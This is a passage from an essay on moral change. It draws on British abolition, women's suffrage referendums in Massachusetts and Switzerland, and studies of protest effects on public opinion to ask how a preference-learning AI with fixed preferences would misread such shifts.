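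Newton may have turned against the trade before the movement began, according to a disputed argument that Tam cites. If so, the campaign gave him the courage or the occasion to say publicly what he already believed. His pamphlet is consistent with either account. Newton is also among the best-documented people involved, whereas even the names of most of the 400,000 people who signed petitions in 1792 are lost. Huzzey explains in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* that Parliament's petitions were destroyed in routine clear-outs or in the fire of 1834.

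Tam also doubts that Anderson's theory fits Britain. The theory requires the oppressed to confront the powerful directly and as equals, but white Britons led the campaign, signed most of the petitions and boycotted sugar. Black abolitionists such as Cugoano were a small minority. Enslaved people had rebelled throughout history, so their resistance alone can't explain why the breakthrough came between 1787 and 1807. Tam's own explanation is national honour. Britons had long accepted the trade as a necessary evil that kept the nation prosperous, and the abolitionists persuaded them to be ashamed of it as a nation.

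Tam's point about timing is good, but it does not make resistance unimportant. Tam accepts that revolts won over some former sailors and slaveholders who became activists, and that British campaigners based many of their arguments on conversations with people who had been enslaved. Resistance may have been necessary for abolition but not sufficient.

A broader complaint is that Anderson draws a general law from the history of one country. In her best-known paper on the subject, which concerns the United States, she concludes that the powerful will not listen to reason until they can no longer routinely enforce their wishes. Denmark looks like a counterexample. It outlawed the transatlantic slave trade in 1792, before Britain did, and Ryrie describes this as the personal initiative of the finance minister, Ernst Schimmelmann, who held slaves himself. Critics add that animals, young children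 and future generations can't organise mass resistance, yet some laws protect them.

The Danish case is weaker than it looks. The law allowed ten more years of trading, in which Danish slaveholders imported record numbers of people, and Schimmelmann hoped that ending the trade would make owners treat their slaves better, not that it would free them. Anderson has also studied other countries, including Britain, Haiti and Jamaica, but the later cases are not independent tests, because British campaigners and the British government directly influenced abolition elsewhere, as Anthis and Anthis (2017) point out in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*. Brown argues on 80,000 Hours that a lasting movement against slavery arose only once in history. If so, any theory of why it arose, including Anderson's, Tam's and his own, rests on a single case.

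### Did industry end slavery?

Some historians don't treat moral values as the main cause of abolition. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams linked abolition to the rise of industrial capitalism and the colonies' shrinking importance to the British economy. David Brion Davis later emphasized ideology. He argued that opposition to slavery grew out of a capitalist outlook and supported that outlook by presenting wage labour as the natural alternative.

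Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, describes how Drescher replied by using the mass petitions to show that support came from all classes and could not have been the work of a capitalist elite. Drescher dismissed the search for a coalition of economic interests behind abolition as "fifty years' futile prospecting". Brown's chronology also counts against the idea that the trade was dying, because the movement began when the trade was at its height.

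Figueroa and Fouka have revived the link with industry in a different form. They matched anti-slavery petitions to about 9,000 parishes in England and Wales and found that parishes on coal-bearing ground sent more petitions as national coal consumption rose. This held after they accounted for the number of local gentry and Quaker meeting houses. In their data on parliamentary votes on the government's 1833 emancipation plan, about 38 per cent of votes were anti-slavery. Members with industrial interests were roughly 27 to 36 percentage points more likely to vote that way than otherwise similar members, and slave owners were about 20 points less likely.

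Figueroa and Fouka's explanation combines interests and values. Few industrialists had financial ties to slavery. In their speeches, including those on other subjects, they used more words about harm and fairness, relative to words about loyalty and authority, than other members did. The explanation does not settle where these values came from.

Their formal model shows how a mass movement can appear without any change of values. A group joins the campaign if

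v ≥ y + c/d,

where v is how much it values abolition, y is its income from slavery, c is the cost of campaigning and d is how much its support raises the chance of success. Suppose a group of manufacturers has v = 5, y = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.1. The right-hand side is 13, so they stay at home. Then industry makes them richer and more influential, while their income from slavery falls. With y = 1 and d = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3, and they join. Their v was 5 throughout.

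A fixed-θ machine could get this kind of history right if it had information about the group's income and influence. But this history covers only part of the evidence. Jones notes Oldfield's finding that abolition was also popular among the middle classes of southern England, who had seen much less industrial upheaval. And a model that takes v as given can't rule out that the campaign raised v.

### What a machine would have learned from Britons in 1780

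A machine that learned preferences in Britain in 1780, and counted only Britons' preferences, would have found millions of people buying sugar and no petitions to Parliament against the slave trade. If it could also read private letters, it would have found a good deal of unease. The natural conclusion would have been that Britons disliked slavery somewhat but preferred to keep it because of what they gained from it.

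This is a fairly accurate description of how people acted in 1780, but a much less reliable guide to what they would have accepted. Ryrie says that most people in earlier centuries saw slavery as they saw poverty, as regrettable but impossible to abolish. A shopper who had never heard anyone propose ending slavery had not chosen it over the alternative, so her purchase of sugar shows little about how she would have voted if offered that choice.

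By 1792, the machine would have to explain hundreds of petitions and a sugar boycott. The boycott would be the better evidence, since signing a petition took little effort and giving up sugar was a daily sacrifice. If the machine's model had a single constant θ, it would have to infer either that Britons had cared this much about slavery in 1780 and had bought sugar by mistake, or that the boycotters were now making a mistake. Brown's account suggests a third possibility, that Britons in 1780 did dislike slavery but actually gave it low priority at the time.

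Whether a higher priority counts as a change of preference depends on how it came about. The Zong case and the Brookes plan gave people new facts or made them think about facts they had avoided. Many Britons also came to believe that God had punished the nation for slavery with defeat in America, and someone who opposed the trade for fear of further punishment had changed a belief rather than a preference. But if some people who already knew the facts had preferred cheap sugar produced with slavery and came to prefer expensive sugar produced without it, the movement changed their preferences. It probably did so for many people, though no surviving evidence shows how many.

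Even the petitions are an imperfect record of what the petitioners wanted. In 1826 leading citizens of Plymouth formally requested a public meeting on "the mitigation of Negro Slavery". Henry Woollcombe, who chaired it, wrote in his diary that its purpose was to improve conditions and gradually abolish slavery. Huzzey thinks the organisers emphasised the milder demand because it would attract the widest support. A machine that inferred their preferences from the wording of the request would have underestimated how much change at least some of them wanted.

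### What changes if it counts the enslaved

If the machine also counts enslaved people, it must first interpret their behaviour, and obedience under threat of mutilation is very weak evidence of consent. Suppose that a woman who wants to be free has a 2 per cent chance of attempting escape in any year, because the punishment is so severe, and that a woman content with slavery has a 0.1 per cent chance. Starting from even odds, ten years without an attempt only lower the odds that she wants freedom to about 0.83 to 1. An attempt after that raises them to about 16.5 to 1. A machine that ignored the punishments would treat the ten years without an attempt as contentment, like the slaveholders who claimed that their workers were happy.

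Next, the machine has to add up the preferences. Suppose that Britain has 12 million people, which is Ryrie's figure, and that each gains 1 from slavery and loses 0.2 from disliking it. If the machine counts only Britons, the total is 9.6 million in favour of slavery. Suppose also that 500,000 people live in slavery in British colonies. If each of them counts equally with a Briton, the total turns negative once each enslaved person loses more than 19.2, or about nineteen times what a Briton gains. The Briton gains cheaper sugar and a share of the profits of trade. The enslaved person loses her freedom, often her children and frequently her life, so it is hard to believe that her loss is that small. On this method, a machine that counted everyone would have condemned slavery in 1780, before there was any movement to learn from.

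But counting everyone does not guarantee that result. If the machine held a simple majority vote and people voted for their own advantage, 12 million Britons would outvote 500,000 enslaved people. Under Anderson's test, the numbers would hardly matter, because a rule that enslaved people could never accept is not one that everybody can will together. Designers would also have to decide whether to count people in West Africa whom traders had not yet captured.

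None of these decisions can be inferred from people's behaviour, and they were what the abolitionists and their opponents were fighting about. In the Zong case, the law treated the drowned captives as lost cargo. In 1787, the potter Josiah Wedgwood's firm designed the movement's emblem, which showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" With this question, the abolitionists were asking Britons to include someone whom their laws left out, not making a claim about what Britons preferred. A designer in 1780 would already have sided with the abolitionists by giving enslaved people equal weight, or with the planters by leaving them out.

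The movement only partly included enslaved people. White abolitionists gave weight to their suffering, but Brown says that they took little interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves and that almost all of them expected freed people to go on working much as before. Tam, drawing on Anderson's work, reports that Black abolitionists wanted full political and legal rights rather than pity and protection.

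The disagreement continued after emancipation. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats post-slavery societies as experiments whose results freed people and their former masters interpreted differently. Many freed people chose to grow food for their own families, work shorter hours and answer to no master. White abolitionists took the fall in plantation output as a sign that freed people were not ready for freedom, and a machine that judged emancipation by that output would have reached the same conclusion.

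## What did the women's suffrage movement change?

Suffrage is a harder case for preference learning than abolition. Nobody had to persuade enslaved people to want freedom, but many women never asked for the vote, and tens of thousands joined organisations that opposed it. A preference-learning system that gave women the same weight as men in the 1890s might still have inferred that most women preferred not to vote.

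### The Massachusetts vote of 1895

In November 1895 Massachusetts held an advisory referendum on whether women should vote in town and city elections. Women in the state could already vote for school committees, and any woman who registered for those elections could vote in the referendum. *Selected Articles on Woman Suffrage* (Phelps, 1910) reprints the figures from an unsigned article that presents the result as a rout for the suffragists.

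| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified to register and vote | at least 575,000 | 560,802 |
| Yes | 22,204 | 86,970 |
| No | 861 | 186,976 |
| Did not answer | about 552,000 | 286,856 |

About 96 per cent of the women who voted said yes, but only 4 per cent of qualified women voted. In 48 towns no woman voted yes. The article's writer concluded that more than 96 per cent of the state's women either preferred things as they were or did not care. The writer drew no such conclusion about the men, although just over half of them also left the question unanswered and only a third voted no.

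Women had organised against suffrage well before the referendum. The National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts* describes a committee of thirteen upper-class Boston women who began writing petitions in 1882 and left male legislators to read them out. In May 1895 the committee became the Massachusetts Association Opposed to the Further Extension of Suffrage to Women. Its members argued that women had more influence without the ballot and that voting would be a burden. Many also feared that working-class, immigrant and non-white women would gain as much say in public affairs as they had. Some Black women opposed suffrage because they expected racism to keep them from voting anyway.

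By 1916 the association had 36,761 members, according to its president, Katharine Balch, in *Anti-Suffrage Essays* (ed. Bernbaum, 1916). That is more than the number of women who voted yes in 1895. The members included cooks, housemaids, doctors and lawyers, and some of the leaders had spent decades on public boards.

### What the women who stayed home wanted

The association's supporters had told women not to vote and announced beforehand that silence would mean "opposition or indifference". Suffragists replied that almost every woman who did vote had voted yes. A machine that learns preferences would have to choose between these readings of the result, or find another, before it could use it.

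| What staying home means | In favour | Opposed | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |
| Indifference | 3.9% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| A social cost that deters both sides equally | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| A social cost so high that one supporter in ten votes | 38.6% | 61.4% | 0% |

If the women who didn't vote were opposed to suffrage, the machine should leave the law alone. If they were indifferent, a machine that added up women's preferences would probably recommend suffrage, because the women who did vote favoured it by 26 to 1. Adding the men's ballots would reverse that recommendation, since the men voted against suffrage by a majority of 100,006 and the women voted for it by a majority of only 21,343.

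The last two rows depend on how likely a supporter was to vote. The number of supporters is about 22,204 divided by that probability. This gives about 554,000 supporters if the probability was 4 per cent, the same as overall turnout, and about 222,000 if it was 10 per cent. If every other woman was opposed, supporters were a majority as long as the probability was below 7.7 per cent.

There are good reasons to think *a* was low. Women had to go before the registrars and answer their questions. Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016) quotes a local newspaper that called the five women who did so in one village "brave ladies". The result would not bind the legislature, and some suffragists wanted a boycott. But opponents had even less reason to turn out, because they had to register as voters to vote against women's suffrage. The third row therefore almost certainly exaggerates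 support.

If women stayed home for fear of disapproval, they were falsifying their preferences. A machine with a fixed θ could correct for this given the value of *a*, but it could not infer *a* from the ballots. A second referendum with the same result would fit every row of the table as well as the first did.

Turnout in elections that count is better evidence. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. An article that Phelps reprints reports that 78 per cent of adult women registered for that year's election and that more than 85 per cent of those voted, or about two-thirds of all adult women. This makes it hard to believe that women were simply uninterested in politics. Yet people may use a right they never wanted. On election day in 1920, a former opponent in Massachusetts said she still didn't believe in suffrage but was "simply doing my political duty". A machine that inferred from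 her vote that she had wanted suffrage would have been wrong.

### Not wanting what one cannot have

All four rows assume that each woman had a settled opinion, or settled indifference, which her behaviour either showed or hid. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that upbringing shaped the opinions themselves. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he considered the objection that women accepted their position voluntarily. He answered that many did not, and that nobody could know how many more would object if they had not been brought up to repress any wish for change. He argued that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", and had used education to get her. On this view, excluding a woman from politics might have led her to sincerely want no part in it.

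American suffragists had already made a similar charge. The movement's founders, quoted in one of the anti-suffrage essays, accused man of trying to make woman "willing to lead a dependent and abject life".

Philosophers now call such a wish an adaptive preference, meaning one shaped by the narrow options a person has had. Jon Elster gave the idea its standard modern treatment in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In Elster's account, an unconscious drive to reduce frustration changes the fox's preference. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible, and with learning from experience. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the option becomes available, whereas someone who has learned that she dislikes grapes will still dislike them when she can reach them.

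Elster criticised the form of utilitarianism that judges a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. If people want only what they can get, a society can score well by offering them very little. A campaigner who makes contented women want the vote lowers the society's score, at least until they win the vote.

The economist Amartya Sen found the same difficulty in data on health. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he discussed a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, whose health was by most accounts no better. Sen concluded that reports of satisfaction are a poor guide to how deprived people are. He proposed looking at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be.

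Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of capabilities that she thinks every government should secure, including political participation. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in rural India who showed no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see it as a wrong. She doesn't think anyone should have to use every capability on the list, so a woman who can vote may choose not to.

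Adaptive preferences create a loop for a machine that acts on them. Suppose a woman values the vote at −1 while the law denies it to her, because she thinks of it as a burden, but would value it at +2 after using it for a few years. A machine that serves her present preference would leave the law as it is, so her preference would stay at −1. If the machine had arrived after she had been voting for a few years, it would have defended her right to vote. Its advice would depend on which law was already in place, even though it could be correct about her current preference in both cases.

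### Who may call a preference adaptive?

Bernbaum complained that suffragists who called indifferent women "unenlightened" were insulting them, not explaining their indifference. The average woman had heard the arguments many times, he wrote, and would have asked for the ballot if she had wanted it. He was a partisan, but philosophers with no sympathy for his cause have raised a related worry. Letting a machine discount any preference that looks adaptive may lead it to ignore people whom others have already ignored.

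Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational. Everyone's wants respond to what is available, and a person who gives up an unattainable career and comes to love another has made no mistake. Bruckner's test is whether she endorses the preference, or would if she thought about it. The leading anti-suffragists pass easily, since they published a journal for thirty years and defended their views in front of hostile audiences. The test helps less with the 552,000 women who stayed home, because a machine would have to guess what each would have endorsed.

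Serene Khader also rejects the picture of deprived women as people who cannot think for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that women who appear to accept an unjust arrangement are often giving up one good to protect another. The Boston committee fits this description, though its members were privileged. They were married to legislators, professors and businessmen, and had influence that a mass electorate might dilute. Their opposition may have been a shrewd defence of their class rather than an adaptation to powerlessness.

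Khader still considers some preferences inappropriately adaptive. They conflict with a person's basic flourishing, they formed under conditions that are bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give them up under better conditions. Outsiders who suspect that someone has such a preference should discuss it with her rather than overrule her. This is less paternalistic than discounting her wishes, but it requires a standard of flourishing that nobody can infer from her behaviour. One could instead ask what she would want with full information and time to reflect, but the answer may also depend on the life she has led.

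Nussbaum's distinction between having an option and using it seems to remove much of the difficulty, since a right to vote does no harm to a woman who ignores it. Bernbaum denied this. He held that the vote was also a duty, which an honourable woman could not accept and then neglect, and that if many voters stayed away, party bosses would control the government. The claim about party bosses is an empirical prediction. The duty was a real burden on women who believed in it, but a fairly small one compared with the exclusion of those who wanted to vote.

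### How Swiss men changed their answer

In Switzerland, the wishes of women were much clearer. According to the Swiss Parliament, 170,397 women and 78,840 men signed a petition for women's suffrage in 1929. Later surveys in Basel, Geneva and Zurich found large majorities of women in favour, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), although a federation of women opposed it. But only men could vote on the question, and they rejected women's suffrage in 1959 before accepting it in 1971. When teachers at a girls' school in Basel went on strike over the 1959 result, some people took the strike as proof that women were not ready for democracy.

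| | 1 February 1959 | 7 February 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered men | 1,480,555 | 1,654,708 |
| Yes | 323,727 (33.1%) | 621,109 (65.7%) |
| No | 654,939 (66.9%) | 323,882 (34.3%) |
| Turnout | 66.7% | 57.7% |

These totals come from *1959 Swiss referendums* and Wikipedia's *1971 Swiss women's suffrage referendum*. They don't show how many men changed their minds, because older men had died and younger ones had come of age between the two votes.

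Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a quarter of those who voted in 1971 had been too young in 1959. If they all voted yes and the older men split as the whole electorate had in 1959, the yes share would be 25 + 0.75 × 33.1, or 49.8 per cent. If a sixth of the 1959 voters had also died, and all of the dead had voted no, the yes share would be about 55 per cent, still well short of the actual 65.7. More realistically, if 80 per cent of the new voters said yes and opponents were no more likely to die than supporters, support among the older men must have risen from 33 to 61 per cent.

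Some of that rise may reflect changes in turnout. The number of registered men who did not vote grew by about 207,000 between the referendums, and opponents who thought the cause was lost may have stayed home. Supporters who had not bothered to vote in 1959 may have done so in 1971. Only a survey that questioned the same men both times could distinguish these shifts in turnout from men changing their minds. Still, unless a good many men changed their minds, the result would have required an unlikely combination of deaths, abstentions and unanimous support among young men.

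Time alone does not produce such a reversal. In Massachusetts, 32 per cent of the men who voted in 1895 said yes. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts 1915 ballot measures* gives 35 per cent for the vote twenty years later. In 1924, with women voting, 65 per cent of voters agreed to strike the word "male" from the state's voting qualifications, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts 1924 ballot measures*. If men cast half of those votes and split as they had in 1915, 95 per cent of women must have voted yes. More probably, many men had changed their answer, though by then the federal constitution had already given women the vote.

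The Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland* credits the Swiss reversal to women's persistence, social liberalisation and pressure from abroad. Any of these could have worked by changing beliefs. Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva, the only cantons with a yes majority in 1959, gave women the vote in cantonal elections that year or the next, so men there had a decade to see the effects before the 1971 referendum. In Geneva the yes vote rose from 60 per cent in 1959 (Le News, *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago*, 2021) to 91 per cent in 1971 (Surf Wiki, *1971 Swiss women's suffrage referendum*).

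The ballots do not show which men had stopped fearing that suffrage would break up families and which had changed what they valued. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men kept refusing women the cantonal vote until the Federal Court overruled them in 1990.

### Did politicians simply want women's votes?

Outside Switzerland, legislators rather than ordinary voters usually decided whether women could vote. The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele argues in *Women & the Vote* (2020) that where some men already had the vote, politicians extended it to women when they faced strong competition and expected women to support their party.

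Suppose a party expects 480,000 of a million men's votes, and so expects to lose. If it thinks a million women would split 55 to 45 in its favour, enfranchising them would raise its share to 51.5 per cent, enough to win. If it expects them to split 45 to 55, its share would fall to 46.5 per cent, and it should oppose enfranchising them. The calculation does not include the leaders' opinion of women's equality. Their goal of winning stays constant while their beliefs about women voters change, so a fixed-θ machine could represent the whole episode.

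Teele's evidence fits this well. In 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia, women won the vote about equally often under heads of government from the left, centre and right. Québec's Liberals stopped resisting women's suffrage when they hoped that women would help them win an election. The only women who gained the vote in Britain's 1918 reform were older and wealthier, which made the reform safer for conservatives.

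The same reasoning made some feminists hesitate about suffrage. In 1922 the Chilean feminist Amanda Labarca worried that women's votes would strengthen the Catholic conservatives. A machine that interpreted such hesitation as contentment with inequality would have been seriously wrong.

The University of Pennsylvania's summary of Teele's book *Forging the Franchise* states that "progressive ideas about women or suffragists' pluck" did not win women the vote. In her essay, Teele gives the movement more credit. She argues that suffragists showed politicians how women were likely to vote and offered an organisation that could bring them to the polls, and that without this pressure the question would not have reached the agenda. Mass Moments' *November 2, 1915* recounts that American suffragists offered to support the First World War in exchange for the vote.

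The route Teele analyses accounts for only about 44 per cent of the countries that enfranchised women. In another 28 per cent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform, which shows little about what local people valued. Her explanation also does not directly cover referendums, because the men who voted in them had no seats to defend. Ballotpedia's *State women's suffrage ballot measures* counts fifteen American states whose voters approved suffrage, nine of them after first refusing it. Other explanations of the American pattern also appeal to circumstances. Braun and Kvasnicka (2010), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, find that the scarcity of women was the most important reason why western states moved first. Arnsbarger looks at whether women's war work changed social norms in Michigan and New York, where voters rejected suffrage before the war and accepted it after the United States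 had joined.

Electoral advantage explains when parliaments gave women the vote better than it explains why the reform lasted and spread. The reform's survival is weak evidence of changed values, because any party that proposes to take the vote from women has to face them at the next election. New constitutions are stronger evidence. Teele notes that every constitution since 1950 that gave men the vote gave it to women on the same terms. Nineteenth-century drafters had routinely left women out, and many later drafters could have done the same without having to answer to women voters. Some may have believed in equality and others may only have wanted to satisfy foreign opinion, but foreign opinion had also changed, since it had once accepted elections in which only men could vote.

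## How often does protest change attitudes, and for how long?

Most large American protests of recent years barely moved public opinion, though a few movements have shifted it by several percentage points. Unlike historians of abolition and suffrage, researchers who study recent protests can survey thousands of people before and after a protest, and compare places where turnout differed by chance. These methods can show that a protest changed how people answer survey questions, but they are much worse at showing whether it changed anyone's values.

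### Rain on Tax Day

Protests tend to be largest where many people already agree with them. If a town holds a big march and later votes for the marchers' party, the march may have persuaded people or may only have shown what they already thought. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to tell these apart. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing American income tax returns, the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held more than 500 rallies. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people came. The organisers had fixed the date in advance, so some rallies happened to have bad weather.

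Madestam and colleagues compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less. They adjusted for past votes, population and how often it usually rained there in April. Rain kept away an average of 96 protesters per county, which is a lot given that the average county had about 160.

Eighteen months later, a national survey asked roughly 1,100 people about their political views. People in districts that had stayed dry were 5.7 percentage points more likely than those in rainy districts to support the Tea Party strongly, where the sample average was 12 per cent. They were also 5.8 points more likely to oppose higher taxes on incomes above $250,000. These estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with a difference of anywhere from about 1 to 11 points. But the Republican share of the 2010 vote was also 1.9 points higher where an extra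 0.1 per cent of the population had protested.

Madestam and colleagues argue that the rallies influenced people's views and did not merely reveal them. Rain is unrelated to people's private views, so the dry counties should have had no more secret sympathisers than the wet ones. If politicians had only been using crowd size to learn what voters wanted, its influence on them should have faded as they got better information, but it did not. They think it more likely that strangers met at the rallies and set up local groups, which went on recruiting. Dry counties had about 13 per cent more Tea Party organisers the following year.

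This is good evidence against the idea that protests only inform politicians, but weaker evidence against Kuran's idea that people hide their opinions. A bigger crowd could have encouraged people who already agreed with the Tea Party to say so, and their openness could have encouraged others to do the same long after the rally.

This result is a problem for a machine that infers preferences from protests. If it had estimated each county's θ from the size of its crowd, it would have attributed the effect of good weather on turnout to stronger conviction. Eighteen months later, its estimates would have looked more accurate, because the larger crowds had helped create the difference between counties that it had inferred.

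### When protest helps the other side

A protest can also turn people against its cause. Reny and Newman's *The Opinion Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest Against Police Violence* cites a study by the political scientist Omar Wasow of how Black-led protests affected news coverage and voting in the 1960s. Wasow looked at how counties that were at least 90 per cent White voted in presidential elections, when the Democrats were already the party more closely associated with civil rights. The Democratic share of the vote was about 1.6 points higher if there had been a nonviolent protest within 100 miles in the two years before the election, and 2.2 to 5.4 points lower if protesters had used violence.

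Wasow also used rainfall to study the violent protests that broke out in 137 places after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. Rain made these protests less likely. He estimates that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share in nearby, mostly White counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain in the days before the assassination had no such effect on the vote, which suggests that the violence, rather than some other feature of rainy counties, was responsible. In 10,000 simulations of the 1968 election without the violence, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon about three-quarters of the time.

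However, a vote for Nixon was not necessarily a vote against racial equality. Someone who had always supported civil rights might have switched parties because the riots made her fear for her safety. Priorities can also change quickly. Between December 1962 and the middle of 1963, the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5 to 48 per cent, and it then fell almost as fast. The protests and the news about them probably made people think about something they usually ignored, since it is unlikely that so many people acquired a new value and lost it again within a couple of years.

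Governments may respond to a protest that the public dislikes. *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest* (Duckman, Manekin and colleagues, 2025) found that violent protests led to both disapproval and policy changes, regardless of the protesters' race. Nonviolent Black protesters received less approval than nonviolent White protesters, but of these two groups, only the Black protesters got a policy response. A law passed after a protest is therefore poor evidence that the public has changed its mind.

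### The George Floyd protests

On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man. A video of the killing spread the next day, and within two days there were protests across the United States. A survey had been questioning about 900 people a day since July 2019, and Reny and Newman used the answers of 378,507 respondents to compare opinion just before and just after the protests spread.

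Views of the police worsened by 0.28 points on a four-point scale, and people's estimates of how much discrimination Black Americans face rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. These are fairly large changes for a few days. But among White respondents, both measures moved back towards their earlier levels over the summer. More of the change persisted among Black, Latino and Asian respondents, at least until the data end in September.

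Almost all of the change in views of the police came from strong Democrats and people who had scored low on measures of racial prejudice. Conservatives and more prejudiced people changed little or only briefly. So the protests mostly affected people who already sympathised with them. This is consistent with many respondents keeping their values and applying them to a shocking new fact. It fits less well with Anderson's account of abolition, in which contention changes the minds of people who have been comfortable with an injustice.

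It is also impossible to tell how much of the effect was due to the protests, because the video and the marches came at almost the same time and either could have changed people's opinion of the police.

Support for the Black Lives Matter movement peaked at 67 per cent during the 2020 protests, according to Pew Research Center. Pew Research Center (2025) found that among Americans who think the country has not made enough progress on racial equality, 49 per cent now doubt that Black people will ever have equal rights, up from 39 per cent in 2020. But people can become more pessimistic about equality while caring about it as much as ever, so this increase does not show that they want it less.

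### Fourteen movements compared

Researchers tend to study famous protests, so their findings may exaggerate what protests usually do. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, tried to avoid this by looking for every major US protest wave between 2017 and 2022. They found fourteen, including the Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives against gun violence, the 2019 climate strike and the Floyd protests. All fourteen had liberal aims.

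They compared national opinion before and after each movement began. They also compared counties that had a protest with counties that did not, which removes the influence of national news but misses any effect the protest had on people elsewhere.

Tweets and Google searches about the protesters' issue rose sharply on the first day of protest, then returned to normal in about ten days to two weeks. More people also named the issue as one of the country's most important problems, but that effect disappeared after three or four months.

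Opinions about policy moved much less. Across the movements with daily survey data, liberal answers rose by 0.8 points on average, and nearly all of that came from the Floyd protests. For movements planned in advance, such as the Women's Marches, the average effect was close to zero. The county comparisons also showed no detectable effect, and their samples were large enough to rule out average changes of more than about one point.

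Size does not explain why the Floyd protests were different. More than four million people joined the first Women's March in January 2017, and it had no consistent effect on attitudes. Gethin and Pons suggest that exceptional media coverage may explain the difference. Their revised paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), adds data on lawmaking and again finds little effect except from the Floyd protests. Gethin and Pons now suggest that disruptive protests achieve more than orderly ones, but also find that protests usually provoke a political backlash only when they turn violent.

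Even the Floyd result may partly reflect people forming an opinion for the first time. Nationally, the share of respondents who gave any opinion on racial issues rose by about four points, and so did the liberal share of those opinions. If 80 out of 100 people had opinions beforehand, split evenly, and four more formed liberal ones, the liberal share would rise from 50 to 52.4 per cent without anybody changing sides. New opinions would then account for more than half of a four-point increase. The people who formed them would not have changed their minds, but they still would not fit the standard assistance game, in which everyone's preference exists from the start.

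It is not obvious how to reconcile these results with the Tea Party study. The Tea Party rallies led to local groups that kept working until the next election, whereas Gethin and Pons note that many recent protests were spontaneous and had no stable leadership. The Tea Party estimates are also imprecise and come from a single movement. Michael Dickens reviewed the most rigorous studies of protest in *Do Protests Work?* (Dickens 2025) and put the probability that protests work in certain contexts at 90 per cent, but warned that it is unclear how well the results generalise. Both judgements seem about right. Protest can change what people say they think, but the typical protest probably doesn't change it enough for a survey to detect.

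### Effects that last for decades

Moral change of the kind that ended slavery takes much longer than the periods these studies cover. Soumyajit Mazumder tried to measure a lasting effect in *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (2018). According to Reny and Newman's summary, Mazumder found that civil rights protests lastingly changed White people's party loyalties, racial prejudice and support for affirmative action.

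Michael Biggs, Christopher Barrie and Kenneth Andrews later re-examined the evidence and disputed that local protests had made White people's racial attitudes more liberal. There are good reasons to be cautious about comparing counties that had protests with those that didn't. Activists did not choose where to protest at random, and whatever made a county a promising place for a sit-in in 1960 could also have made its White residents more liberal decades later. These differences between counties are not random, as rain on a particular afternoon is, so researchers have to rely entirely on statistical adjustments to account for them. Many of the people who saw the protests have also since died or moved away.

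Protests may have their most durable effects on children. Gethin and Pons cite research by Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy on the first Earth Day, a day of environmental protests in 1970. The protests increased long-run support for protecting the environment, but only among people who were of school age at the time. A survey of adults in the following weeks would probably have found no such effect.

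This suggests how a society's values could change even if adults rarely change theirs. Suppose people are adults for 60 years, so that one adult in 60 is replaced each year. If 80 per cent of new adults support some reform, compared with 20 per cent of the adults who die, support will rise by one percentage point a year. That is enough to transform a society over a lifetime, but too slow to explain how Swiss men reversed their vote on women's suffrage in twelve years.

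Ordinary polls cannot show how much each process contributes, because they question different people each time. A panel survey returns to the same people. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed the same people three times, two years apart.

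The method depends on the third interview. Suppose someone answers 2 on a five-point scale in the first interview and 4 in the second. If she has changed her mind for good, the best guess for her third answer is about 4. If she has a settled view and her answers merely vary around it, the first answer is as informative as the second, and the best guess is about 3. Kiley and Vaisey found that most questions fitted the second pattern better. Much of what looked like a change of mind was either temporary or a measurement error.

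Lasting change did occur, and it was somewhat more common among younger people. It was also somewhat more common for public behaviour and beliefs about high-profile issues than for private attitudes. Protest movements mostly campaign on high-profile issues, so they may address the questions on which adults are most open to change.

These results are mostly consistent with the assumption of a constant θ. Over four years, a model that gives each person fixed preferences and some random error will describe most people's answers to most questions quite well. It can also track change in a society whose generations differ, as long as modelers add the preferences of each new adult and remove people who have died. But the model would take those new preferences as given, so if a protest had helped to form them when the adults were children, the model could not represent that effect.

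### Different answers to the same question

People also change their answers when no one has tried to persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session had 60 choices, and six cases appeared twice. To keep participants from recognising the repeats, the researchers changed the order of the features and sometimes swapped the patients' sides of the screen.

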